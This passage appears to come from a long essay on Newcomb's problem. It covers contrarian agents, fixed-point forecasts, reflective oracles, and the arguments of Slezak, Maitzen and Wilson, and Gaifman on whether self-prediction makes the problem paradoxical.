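The contrarian's payoff depends on which situation the predictor considers. If the predictor instead filled the box for agents that would one-box on seeing it empty, the contrarian would find the million, take both boxes, and leave with $1,001,000.

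MacDermott and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. They represent problems as graphs in which arrows show what depends on what. If the prediction depends on the decision, and the agent sees the prediction before deciding, the arrows form a loop. But if the prediction depends on the rule, there is no loop, because looking into the box doesn't change the agent's rule.

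They also calculate average payoffs with a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate. Agents that always two-box get $11,000, and agents that one-box only if the box is full get $990,010. The contrarian gets $10,010 by the same arithmetic, because the predictor occasionally fills the box by mistake.

Predicting the agent's response to a full box makes accuracy possible only if the agent learns the prediction by looking in the box. It doesn't help against the earlier kind of contrarian, which ignores the boxes, runs the predictor on its own text and does the opposite of the prediction. That agent makes a prediction about its response to a full box false, just as it made a prediction about its action false.

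### Forecasts that are probabilities

Suppose the predictor announces a probability p that a contrarian agent will one-box, and the agent reacts by one-boxing with probability 1 − p. If the predictor announces 0.9, the agent one-boxes 10 per cent of the time. The forecast is correct when p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. This forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it remains correct after the agent reacts to it.

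However, a forecast of 1/2 doesn't determine what the predictor should put in the box. If the predictor tosses a coin to decide, the contents match the agent's choice half the time, which is no better than a guess by someone who knows nothing about the agent. One-boxing then pays $500,000 on average and two-boxing pays $501,000. One-boxers no longer find the million more often than two-boxers, so even the expected-payoff argument favours two-boxing.

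The search for forecasts that stay accurate after they are published began in the social sciences. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to them. Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), replied with the same mathematical argument. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets it out for a market price. Let R(x) be the price that results if forecasters publish the prediction x. The forecasters need a prediction for which R(x) = x.

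Suppose that suppliers who expect a high price produce more, so that R(x) = 12 − x/2. A forecast of $10 then leads to a price of $7, but a forecast of $8 leads to a price of $8.

Such a prediction always exists if R is continuous and its values are bounded. Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome. To prove the result for a single probability, let r(p) be the probability that the agent one-boxes after hearing p. The difference r(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. If r is continuous, the difference can't change sign without passing through zero, so r(p) = p for some p. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

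The argument fails without continuity. Suppose a stricter contrarian one-boxes whenever p is at most 1/2 and two-boxes whenever p is higher. The probability of one-boxing, r, then jumps from 1 to 0 as p rises above 1/2, so r never equals p and no forecast is correct.

Votes in an election also come in whole numbers. Suppose 100 voters give a candidate 51 votes if the forecast for her is 50 or fewer, and 50 votes if it is higher. Every whole-number forecast is then wrong. The best forecasts miss by one vote, but that vote decides whether she has a majority. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a 1982 paper in the journal Inquiry, claims to refute Simon's argument.

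Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that they have to know R, which includes how much people will believe them. According to Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

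Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find suitable forecasts by trial and error, without assuming continuity. The forecaster makes many forecasts, observes the reactions and corrects for past errors. The finished predictor picks one of its earlier forecasting rules at random for each new forecast. Its forecasts match the outcomes on average, with an error that shrinks as the number of trials grows.

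The stricter contrarian always one-boxes after hearing 0.5 and two-boxes after hearing 0.5001. If a predictor announces each number half the time, the average forecast is almost exactly 0.5, and the agent one-boxes half the time. These forecasts look accurate only under tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike, so Perdomo limits his guarantee in such cases to tests that vary continuously with the forecast.

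He also shows that forecasts that pass these tests can be nearly useless. In his example, translated to Newcomb's problem, an agent that hears a forecast probability p of one-boxing will one-box with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a random mixture of 0.5 and a slightly higher number is correct on average. Such a forecast gives the predictor almost no idea what the agent will do. If the predictor announced 0 instead, it would be slightly wrong about the probability, but the agent would two-box 99 per cent of the time, so the predictor would be nearly certain what to put in the box.

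### Reflective oracles

The agents discussed so far react to an announced forecast. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead describes a device that agents can consult about one another and about themselves. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same device. A halting oracle can't do this in general, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, not programs that use the oracle.

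If M always halts and returns 0 or 1, a reflective oracle O obeys these rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds.

A contrarian agent asks the oracle whether its probability of one-boxing is above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the agent would always two-box. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the agent would always one-box. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random. It answers yes half the time, so the agent one-boxes half the time.

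If the agent asks about 90 per cent instead, the same reasoning gives a probability of one-boxing of exactly 0.9. The oracle answers yes one time in ten, and the agent one-boxes the other nine. A predictor that knew this and filled the box would be right 90 per cent of the time, so a contrarian's action can still be fairly predictable.

Fallenstein and colleagues use another fixed-point argument to prove that a reflective oracle exists. An infinite table can list the probability that the oracle says yes to each question and the probability that each program returns 1. To revise the table, we change the entry for a question about M and p to 1 if the table gives M a probability above p, and to 0 if it gives M a probability below p. If the two are equal, any entry is allowed. We work out the new entry for a program from its next step. If that step is a fair coin toss, for instance, the new entry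 is the average of the current entries for the two ways the program can continue.

A table that counts as a revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem that covers infinite tables guarantees that such a table exists. Reactions need not be continuous, because the oracle may answer at random. The strict contrarian's reaction jumps from 1 to 0, and random answers at the jump supply all the values in between.

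This doesn't help a predictor fill the box correctly for the contrarian that asks about 50 per cent. Suppose the predictor asks the oracle the same question as the agent and fills the box if the answer is yes. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle's random answers to separate calls are independent, even for the same question, so the box matches the agent's choice half the time. A predictor that randomizes also has to hide the result, because it does worse with transparent boxes. An agent that one-boxes only if it sees an empty box still one-boxes with probability 1/2, so the oracle's answers remain correct, but the contents are wrong every time.

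The contrarian and the predictor are in effect playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents that use a reflective oracle to choose the action with the best causal effects play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, this means both players choose at random with equal odds. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent always two-boxes if it only wants money, since taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. The oracle then returns, without randomizing, the answer that the agent won't one-box, and the predictor is always right.

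The requirement that an oracle be reflective doesn't always determine its answers. If an agent asks whether it is more than 50 per cent likely to one-box, then one-boxes on a yes and two-boxes on a no, it may one-box always, never or half the time, depending on which reflective oracle it consults. The predictor and the agent must therefore consult the same one.

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford describes a 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein that uses these oracles for agents that learn about each other over repeated games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), on the same problem, describes the assumption that all players share an oracle as hard to justify. It presents building an oracle as more promising, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can approach their answers through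 a series of guesses, though it may never be able to tell how close it is.

### Nozick's rule for agents that randomize

Nozick's being leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. For these choosers, it only has to predict how they will decide, not which action will result. It can be right about everyone who randomizes, but even those who end up one-boxing find the box empty.

The rule greatly affects payoffs. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 0.51, using a coin the predictor can't foresee. If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not, the agent gets an average of $1,000,490, which is $490 more than it would get by always one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box with probability 0.51, the agent averages $510,490. Under Nozick's rule, it averages $490. An agent that wants money therefore has no reason to randomize against Nozick's being.

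But the rule doesn't stop an agent that wants to prove the being wrong. If the agent works out that the being has predicted a coin toss, it can put the coin away and one-box.

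## Is Newcomb's problem a paradox of the same kind as the liar?

Newcomb's problem isn't a paradox of the same kind as the liar, because the situation it describes can occur without contradiction. It becomes one if we add an agent that learns the prediction and always does the opposite.

The liar paradox comes from the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true, so neither answer is consistent. Some philosophers think that Newcomb's problem is also defective and that neither choice is right, which they call the "no-box" view. Their reasons differ widely, and only some involve self-reference.

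### Slezak's argument

The philosopher Peter Slezak draws the closest comparison with the liar. He wanted to explain why nearly thirty years of work on the problem had produced no accepted solution. His argument, which Slezak published in *Rational Decision Theory* (1998), has four premises:

1. Paradoxes like the liar need both self-reference and negation. "This sentence is true" refers to itself but is harmless, because it contains no negation.
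2. The self-reference can be indirect. Suppose one sentence reads "The next sentence is true" and the next reads "The previous sentence is false". Neither is paradoxical alone, but together they produce a contradiction.
3. Newcomb's problem contains indirect self-reference. To choose, the agent must consider what the predictor did, which depends on how the agent deliberates. The agent is therefore deliberating about its own deliberation.
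4. Newcomb's problem also contains negation, because the agent is trying to do the opposite of what the predictor expects.

Slezak concludes that the circumstances of the choice are logically impossible, and not just far-fetched.

To support the fourth premise, Slezak simplifies the problem. There are two boxes, X and Y, and the predictor puts a million dollars in the one it expects you not to choose. Suppose you lean towards X. The predictor will have foreseen this and put the money in Y, so you should choose Y. But it will have foreseen that too, so you should go back to X, and so on. Slezak compares this to the way the liar sentence seems to switch between true and false. He thinks the original problem has the same form, and that its more complicated payoffs only distract from it.

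In a later version, Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reduces the argument to two statements:

- I choose the opposite of what the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts what I choose.

Together they imply "I choose the opposite of what I choose", which has the same form as the liar. The demon in his story is right only 95 per cent of the time, but this step requires a demon that is always right. A third paper, *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (Slezak, 2006), presents the analysis as an improvement on related ideas by Roy Sorensen, Graham Priest, and Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson.

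Only the second statement is part of Newcomb's problem. With boxes X and Y, the agent always gains by defying the forecast, whereas in Newcomb's problem it gains only by defying a forecast of one-boxing. Slezak finds the missing negation in the dominance argument, which he treats as an attempt to outsmart the predictor. Nozick had already rejected that reading.

Slezak also compares the predictor to the demon that Descartes imagined might be deceiving him about everything. He thinks Newcomb's demon thwarts our choices the way Descartes's demon thwarts our beliefs. This fits the X and Y boxes, where anyone the demon predicts correctly gets nothing, but not Newcomb's problem, where the demon gives a million dollars to everyone it correctly expects to one-box.

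### The maximiser's equations

It might still seem that an agent trying to get as much money as possible must reach a contradiction. *Newcomb's Paradox*, a web page by Dmytry, works out what such an agent would do.

Let U(a) be the payoff of action a, where 1 is one-boxing and 2 is two-boxing. Let argmax U be the action with the highest payoff. An ideal agent takes this action and a perfect predictor forecasts it, so argmax U is both the choice and the forecast. The payoffs are:

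| Forecast (argmax U) | U(1) | U(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $1,000 |

If argmax U is 1, the first row applies, where two-boxing pays more, so argmax U is 2, which is a contradiction. If argmax U is 2, the second row applies, where two-boxing again pays more, which agrees with the assumption. Two-boxing is therefore the only consistent solution.

The definition is circular, because U depends on argmax U, which depends on U. A program that tried to calculate U from the definition would never finish. Dmytry infers that the predictor can't work by running a copy of this agent. The world program can call A() because proof-based agents only prove things about their payoffs and never have to run the world program.

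The equations seem to show that two-boxing is rational when the predictor is perfect. But *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie, 1991) reports a widely held view that only one-boxing would be rational if the predictor were known never to be wrong.

The equations can't settle the matter, because the definition of U already assumes the dominance argument. When we compare the two payoffs in a row, we hold the forecast fixed and change the choice. In the solution, U(1) is 0 because one-boxing would pay nothing if the predictor had wrongly forecast two-boxing, but this predictor is never wrong.

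We could instead let V(a) be the payoff of action a when the predictor correctly forecasts a. Then V(1) is $1,000,000 and V(2) is $1,000, so an agent that maximises V one-boxes, and the predictor forecasts this correctly. These equations also have exactly one solution. So we can't use consistency to decide whether a rational agent should maximise U or V, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

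Dmytry also finds it misleading to read the solution as advice. In his example, the predictor puts money in whichever of two transparent boxes, P and Q, it expects the agent not to choose. The prediction is correct only if the agent takes the box it can see is empty, which is obviously not the best choice.

These are Slezak's X and Y boxes made transparent. Dmytry's solution requires the prediction to be correct but doesn't require the agent to maximise its payoff. If we require both, as in the equations for U, there is no solution. If the best action were to take P, the money would be in Q, and taking Q would be better. The same argument rules out taking Q. In Slezak's simplified problem, then, an agent that wants money faces a contradiction like the liar's, but in the original problem it doesn't.

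Dmytry concludes that solutions to such equations describe what must be true for the predictor to exist, and that something must limit either what the agent knows or what it can choose. When the agent is smaller than its environment, he thinks the paradox arises from how we represent the environment.

### Counting the solutions

We can use the same method to test the comparison with the liar in general, by counting the solutions, or ways of satisfying all the conditions at once. The conditions contradict each other only if there are no solutions. A solution for a sentence is a truth value it can consistently have, and a solution for a prediction problem is a choice together with a correct prediction of that choice.

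| Conditions | Consistent solutions |
|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | none |
| "This sentence is true" | two: true or false |
| Newcomb's story with a perfect predictor | two: one-boxing or two-boxing |
| The same, and the agent takes whatever pays more given the forecast | one: two-boxing |
| The same, but the agent does the opposite of the forecast | none |
| Slezak's boxes X and Y with a perfect predictor | two: X or Y |
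| The same, and the agent takes the box with the money | none |

Two simple agents, one whose code just returns 1 and one whose code just returns 2, give both solutions to Newcomb's story. The world program runs to the end with either agent, so the circumstances are logically possible, contrary to Slezak's claim. Even his simplified problem is possible, although an agent that always chooses X always finds it empty.

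By this count, Newcomb's story is like "This sentence is true", which Slezak himself considers harmless. They differ in that the agent's code determines whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes, while nothing seems to determine whether the sentence is true or false. A story that leaves a choice open should have more than one solution.

Newcomb's problem has the liar's count of zero only if the agent learns the forecast and does the opposite. Neither condition is part of Newcomb's story.

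Slepnev and Nesov's agent with a provability oracle has the self-reference in Slezak's third premise, yet no contradiction follows. The agent reasons about a world program that contains its own code, proves what each action would pay, and one-boxes. Slezak could reply that the contradiction arises only in deliberation, which would exclude a program that just returns 1, but this agent does something much like deliberating.

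This agent succeeds partly because it can't prove what it will do before it chooses. Slezak's argument is more convincing for an agent that first tries to predict its own choice and then tries to do better by choosing differently. In *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposes to exclude circular reasoning about choices by a principle similar to those Russell and others used against the logical paradoxes.

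Slezak also offers a psychological explanation. He thinks Newcomb's problem is a cognitive illusion, and that people waver between the two choices as they do about the liar. The count doesn't refute this, but most of the letters Nozick reported on favoured one choice or the other. This looks more like settled disagreement than wavering, although people who write letters may be unusually sure of themselves.

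### Brain scans and common causes

Slezak would object to using a computer program as a counterexample. He thinks the story makes the link between the choice and the contents of the box supernatural, so anyone who gives that link an ordinary cause is changing the problem. But Nozick left the method of prediction open. A claim that the story is logically impossible must cover every method, so one ordinary predictor is enough to refute it.

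Slezak argues mainly against Simon Burgess's *The Newcomb problem* (2004), which treats the forecast and the choice as effects of an ordinary common cause. As Slezak describes this view, the predictor scans the agent's brain, and the brain's state at that moment leads to both the forecast and the later decision.

A standard example of a common cause is an imaginary gene that causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. If smoking itself does no harm, giving it up can't protect anyone who has the gene. By analogy, one-boxing can't put money in the box, so Burgess recommends two-boxing.

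Slezak replies that the only relevant brain state is the decision itself. The predictor can't respond to that state without backward causation, which the story rules out. If the predictor responds to an earlier state, the agent might change its mind after the scan. But a reliable predictor would have foreseen this, so Slezak thinks the earlier state was the wrong one to scan.

This doesn't follow, because an earlier state can determine the later decision, including any change of mind. In the world program, the agent's code exists before either call to A() and is the common cause of both results. Both calls have to return the same value, so the agent can't deviate from the forecast.

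Burgess says the agent can influence the common cause by committing itself to one-boxing. Slezak thinks this is a futile attempt to trick the predictor, and compares it to the story of a servant who tries to escape Death by fleeing to Samarra, where Death has an appointment with him. Slezak is right that an agent can't fool a perfect predictor by committing to one box and then taking both. But this doesn't make Newcomb's problem contradictory, because the predictor will leave the opaque box empty for such an agent, which will get $1,000.

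Slezak proposes an experiment using scalp electrodes, which can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. A computer could use this signal to fill the opaque box or leave it empty before the conscious decision. According to Slezak, this would present the person with exactly the same choice as Newcomb's problem. If so, the circumstances can't be logically impossible, since no experiment could produce logically impossible circumstances. Slezak says the experiment would show that it is futile to include a prediction of one's own behaviour in one's deliberations. This may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that the circumstances are logically impossible.

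Burgess's later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), aims to re-establish the problem's legitimacy against arguments by Slezak, Priest, and Maitzen and Wilson.

### Maitzen and Wilson's hidden regress

Maitzen and Wilson (2003) claim in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that nobody can understand the story, because a full description of the circumstances would be infinitely long. They don't claim that the story contradicts itself.

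The argument starts with an agent that has no belief about whether the contents of the opaque box depend on a forecast. It has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so it should take both boxes. To face Newcomb's problem, the agent must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes the agent will take.

Maitzen and Wilson then ask in which circumstances the agent will take that many boxes. The agent must believe in those circumstances that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take, since two-boxing would otherwise be trivially right. But this description again refers to how many boxes the agent will take, so the same question arises again, and so on forever.

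Replacing "how many boxes it will take" with "two boxes" would stop the regress. But an agent that believes the predictor forecast two-boxing also believes that the opaque box is empty, so it should obviously take both. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that the original phrase either makes the problem trivial or requires an endless description, however reliable the predictor is and however it makes its forecasts.

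However, a forecast can identify a choice without describing the agent's beliefs. For example, it can be about how many boxes the agent will take in a certain room at noon tomorrow. The agent's beliefs will affect the choice whether or not the forecast mentions them. The agent can also believe that its choice has been forecast without believing that two-boxing was forecast, just as someone can believe that an envelope contains the winner's name without knowing who won.

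Programs give another reason to reject the regress. A program can refer to its own complete text, and the agent and the world can each have the other's source code, even though all the texts are finite. Replacing each reference with the text it refers to could go on forever, but we can understand and run the programs without doing this.

Maitzen and Wilson consider an objection that removes the predictor and supposes only that the agent believes the box is probably full if it one-boxes and probably empty if it two-boxes. They reply that these conditional probabilities are defined only if one-boxing has a probability above zero, but that a rational agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero unless it already accepts the conditional probabilities. So each belief depends on the other, which they see as another infinite regress.

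Yet the two beliefs can be consistent if the agent holds them together. For example, the agent can assign these probabilities:

| | Full box | Empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Two-boxing | 0.5% | 49.5% |

One-boxing then has a probability of 50 per cent, and the box is 99 per cent likely to be full if the agent one-boxes. An agent can also consistently reject the conditional probabilities and be certain it will two-box. So there are again two solutions, as with "This sentence is true". The circle doesn't determine which beliefs the agent should start with, but it doesn't make either set incomprehensible.

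Another objection is that game theory is full of similar circularity, since a rational player has to assume that the other player is rational. Maitzen and Wilson reply that a circular definition of rationality would tell us nothing unless we already understood the word. A third objection is that people seem to understand the idea that God foresees every action, even though anyone who believes it must believe that God foresees actions influenced by that very belief. Maitzen and Wilson doubt that anyone understands this idea, and say that they themselves don't.

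Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. In their view, a rational player cooperates only if she believes that the other player will cooperate. The other player's choice depends on a similar belief about her, so a full description of the game never ends. But two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is a short program that cooperates only if it proves that the other will. FairBots may not be rational players in Maitzen and Wilson's sense, but they show that two choices can depend on each other in this way without an infinite description.

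Maitzen and Wilson also use the liar as an example of something that seems comprehensible but may not be, because on one standard view the liar sentence doesn't express any claim. They don't use it to show that Newcomb's problem is contradictory. Slezak objects that the liar causes trouble precisely because we understand it, and he thinks their regress is only a symptom of a perfectly intelligible circle. If he is right, their claim that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem fails even if his own argument succeeds.

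### Sorensen, Priest and Jeffrey

Slezak presents Sorensen, Priest and the logician Richard Jeffrey as allies, but their reasons differ from his and from one another's.

According to Slezak, Sorensen's 1987 paper *Anti-Expertise, Instability, and Rational Choice* traces the problem to instability. A choice is unstable if deciding on it gives the agent a reason to choose something else. Both choices are unstable with Slezak's boxes X and Y. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is unstable for an agent that accepts the dominance argument. Once it is sure it will one-box, it expects a full box and wants the extra $1,000 too. But if it is sure it will two-box, it expects an empty box and still prefers to take both. It therefore two-boxes, which is also the solution to the maximiser's equations. Instability can explain why such an agent doesn't one-box, but it doesn't show that the agent has no right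 choice.

Priest's 2002 paper treats Newcomb's problem as a rational dilemma, in which rationality requires each of two incompatible actions. The count of solutions doesn't refute this view, because the conflict is between requirements on the agent rather than events in the story. The count shows that the situation is possible, which it must be for the agent to have conflicting obligations in it. Someone who disagrees with Priest has to find a fault in the expected-payoff argument or the dominance argument.

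Priest's view of the liar also differs from the one assumed in the count. He argues that some contradictions are true and that the liar sentence is both true and false. On his view, the liar sentence and Newcomb's problem might both involve real contradictions, but this wouldn't make either meaningless.

In 1983, Jeffrey thought Newcomb's problem might refute Bayesianism, the approach to decisions based on an agent's own probabilities. By 2004, he no longer considered Newcomb's problem a real decision problem, and compared it to Escher's staircase, which seems to climb continuously but returns to where it started. Slezak takes this comparison to support his own view and says he can state it more precisely.

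But Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, explains that Jeffrey was worried about how much evidence the agent has, not about a contradiction in the story. The agent knows so much about the correlation between its actions and the state of the world that it can't regard its choice as a cause of what happens. It therefore can't see itself as choosing freely, so Jeffrey concluded that it isn't making a decision.

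The count doesn't refute this either, because a story can be consistent without containing a free choice. A critic could accept that the two programs return 1 and 2 as described and still deny that either decides anything.

Joyce thinks Jeffrey misunderstood the evidence available to a deliberating agent. An agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. By making up her mind, she can create new evidence about her action that outweighs the earlier correlations. Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, and that Newcomb problems are real decisions.

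## May an agent use a prediction of its own choice as a reason?

An agent may hold beliefs about what it will choose, but using such a belief as a reason for the choice can make its reasoning circular. The philosopher Haim Gaifman concludes that an agent should not use forecasts of its own choice in deliberation. Some philosophers go further and deny that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own options, a view that is harder to defend.

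### A bonus for acting irrationally

Gaifman begins with a puzzle he calls the Irrational Man. Two boxes hold $10 each, and Adam may take the left box or both. Mr Z, a perfect reasoner whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally.

Without the promise of a bonus for choosing irrationally, Adam should obviously take both boxes. He therefore considers taking only the left one, because that would be irrational and earn him the bonus. But if he expects $100 for it, taking only the left box is rational, so it earns no bonus. Taking both boxes to earn the bonus fails in the same way. Whichever option he picks, he will immediately wish he had picked the other.

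According to Gaifman, Adam should ignore the promise and take both boxes for $20. The paradox then seems to return, because if taking both boxes is the only rational choice, taking one is irrational and should earn the bonus. Gaifman replies that the promise never gave Adam a condition he could aim to satisfy, so he can't use it as a reason at this stage either.

The promise still makes sense to everyone else. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing it was the worse choice, Mr Z would owe him $100. Gaifman therefore rejects the suggestion that the game is simply inconsistent. Adam's options and their payoffs remain clear, and only a rational agent trying to earn the bonus can't use the promise.

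In a companion puzzle, Mr Z offers the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and gets $120. Now suppose opening the second box costs $11. If the bonus counted as a reward for opening it, the $11 would be worth paying. But paying $11 to get $10 is irrational, so Adam would lose the bonus. Like "This sentence is true", the puzzle contains no contradiction, but the bonus still can't give Adam a reason to open the second box.

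### Cassandra's second prediction

Gaifman's next case involves an ordinary forecast. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting people's behaviour, warns Eve that Clive probably won't keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve hears of this prediction.

Eve averages Cassandra's probabilities with her own, giving more weight to Cassandra because of her record. Refusing the loan is worth 0 to Eve. Gaifman's figures for lending are:

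| If Eve lends | Value to Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability | Average, Cassandra's weight 0.8 | Average, Cassandra's weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Clive never repays | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Expected value of lending | | 8.9 | −3.3 | −0.86 | +0.36 |

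At a weight of 0.8, lending has a negative expected value, so Eve should refuse. But refusing makes Cassandra's second prediction false, which damages her record and lowers her weight to 0.7. Lending now has a positive expected value, so Eve should lend. But lending would make the prediction true and raise Cassandra's weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse.

The circle doesn't depend on fine calculations. In a simpler version, Eve follows the advice of anyone whose predictions have come true at least 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows her heart, which tells her to lend. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, the record becomes seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, and she should have followed her heart. If she lends, it becomes eight out of nine, or 89 per cent, and she should have followed the advice.

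Gaifman's solution is that Eve can't both base a choice on Cassandra's advice and use that choice to judge the advice. She should ignore the second prediction and refuse the loan. The failed prediction goes on Cassandra's record for future decisions, and Gaifman thinks Eve has no rational ground for regret.

This last claim is doubtful. Once the failure is on the record, Eve's own formula gives Cassandra a weight of 0.7 and favours lending. If Clive asked again the next morning, Eve should apparently say yes, although she has learned nothing new about Clive. Gaifman's rule lets Eve avoid the circularity while she is deciding, but it doesn't explain why she should be content with the decision afterwards.

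### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman writes a choice in the form "I make A true, for reasons R", where A is something the agent can bring about. Under his acyclicity principle, R may refer to A but not, directly or indirectly, to the choosing of A.

Suppose Mr Z offers you $100 for making A true. You then have a reason to make A true. If he instead offers you $100 for *choosing* to make A true, you can make A true and try to convince him that you meant to, but you can't form an intention merely in order to have it.

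The principle has one exception, for choices that send a signal to someone else. Gaifman goes to the airport to meet a friend who doesn't need his help, because he wants her to know that he chose to come. His reason refers to his own choice, but only as something she will have a belief about. He thinks sending such a signal to oneself is pointless.

Some forecasts that seem to break the rule are harmless. Suppose Gaifman knows his preferences but is slow at arithmetic, and a friend who calculates faster tells him that he will choose A. He can believe her and choose A, because he is relying on her arithmetic. This works only if she has worked out what his own calculation would give. If she had just predicted that he would do whatever she announced, any announcement would have been correct, and he would have learned nothing about which option was better.

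An agent that decides to toss a coin may also estimate how the coin will land. According to Gaifman, the agent has already chosen when it decides to toss, and the rest is only carrying out the choice.

Apart from such cases, the principle excludes any reason that relies on how likely the agent is to choose A, because such a reason refers to the choosing of A. The diagonal step is a formal counterpart, but it makes a proof of the agent's action unavailable. Gaifman's principle instead requires an agent to ignore a forecast, even one that someone has just announced.

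### What the principle implies for Newcomb's problem

An agent's other beliefs can also imply an estimate of its own choice without the agent noticing. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's boxes thinks the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, whichever choice the agent makes, and also thinks the opaque box is 60 per cent likely to be full. These two beliefs imply that the agent is just over 60 per cent likely to one-box. To block such calculations, Gaifman requires the agent to treat its choice as probabilistically independent of every event that it thinks the choice has no bearing on.

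He applies this first to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other player gets 0. If the two choices are independent, a rational player defects. The writer Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation because two rational players will reason alike, so both will cooperate or both will defect. Gaifman rejects this argument as circular because it uses the player's own choosing as a premise. The argument also undermines itself, since a player who concludes that the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

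Gaifman would accept an argument for cooperation based on other evidence that the actions match. The philosopher David Lewis thought that mere similarity between the players could be such evidence. With the payoffs above, a player who maximises expected payoff cooperates if the probability that the other player's action matches its own, averaged over its two options, is above 0.55. If mutual cooperation yields 1,000 and defecting adds only 1, a probability above 0.5005 is enough. But Gaifman points out that similar players may still act independently, just as two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land independently.

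The coins are a poor model for programs. Two coins can land differently because different influences act on each toss, but two copies of a deterministic program must give the same output on the same input. An agent can learn this from the code without first asking how rational players choose, so it seems to be the kind of evidence that Gaifman allows.

In Newcomb's problem, Gaifman favours one-boxing. He considers a player, again called Eve, who has seen many rounds in which one-boxers found a full box and two-boxers an empty one. If she believed that her choice had no bearing on what she finds, his principle would require her to ignore this record, and she should take both boxes. But he doubts that she can believe this given the evidence. He concludes that "agency wins" over causality, and that Eve shouldn't treat the contents of the box as given, even though they are already settled.

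Lewis, a two-boxer, said it wasn't his fault that he would end up poorer, because the game rewards irrational people. Gaifman replies that Eve can avoid this by taking one box. He compares Lewis to someone who sees a coin land tails 90 times out of 100, keeps betting on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical, and blames nature for his losses. Gaifman also predicts that Lewis would soon switch to one-boxing if the game became common.

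The acyclicity principle alone doesn't imply this verdict. Two-boxers can accept the principle and conclude that Eve should ignore the correlation, because they hold that her choice has no bearing on the box. One-boxers can also accept it while denying that the contents are independent of her choice, so the principle doesn't settle Nozick's question of whether choosing influences the contents.

### Probabilities for one's own options

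Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend a stronger restriction, which Levi put in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two versions of it. According to the weak thesis, a deliberating agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of its options. According to the strong thesis, it assigns them no probabilities at all. Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that even the weak thesis claims too much, but he continued to defend the strong one.

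Gaifman presents Spohn's ban as a consequence of his own principle, but he also calls an agent's probabilities for its own actions harmless as long as they don't affect the deliberation. An agent that maximises expected payoff needs only the probability of each outcome given each action. It can change its estimate of how likely it is to take an action without changing those conditional probabilities.

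One argument for the strong thesis comes from betting. The odds at which a person will bet on rain should show how probable they think rain is, but Spohn argues that odds can't show a person's probabilities for their own actions. In Rabinowicz's example, an agent prefers action B to action A but would switch to A for a gain of more than $4. A bet on A that costs $10 and pays $15 offers a gain of $5, so the agent takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same odds, but the agent declines it because the gain is only $2.

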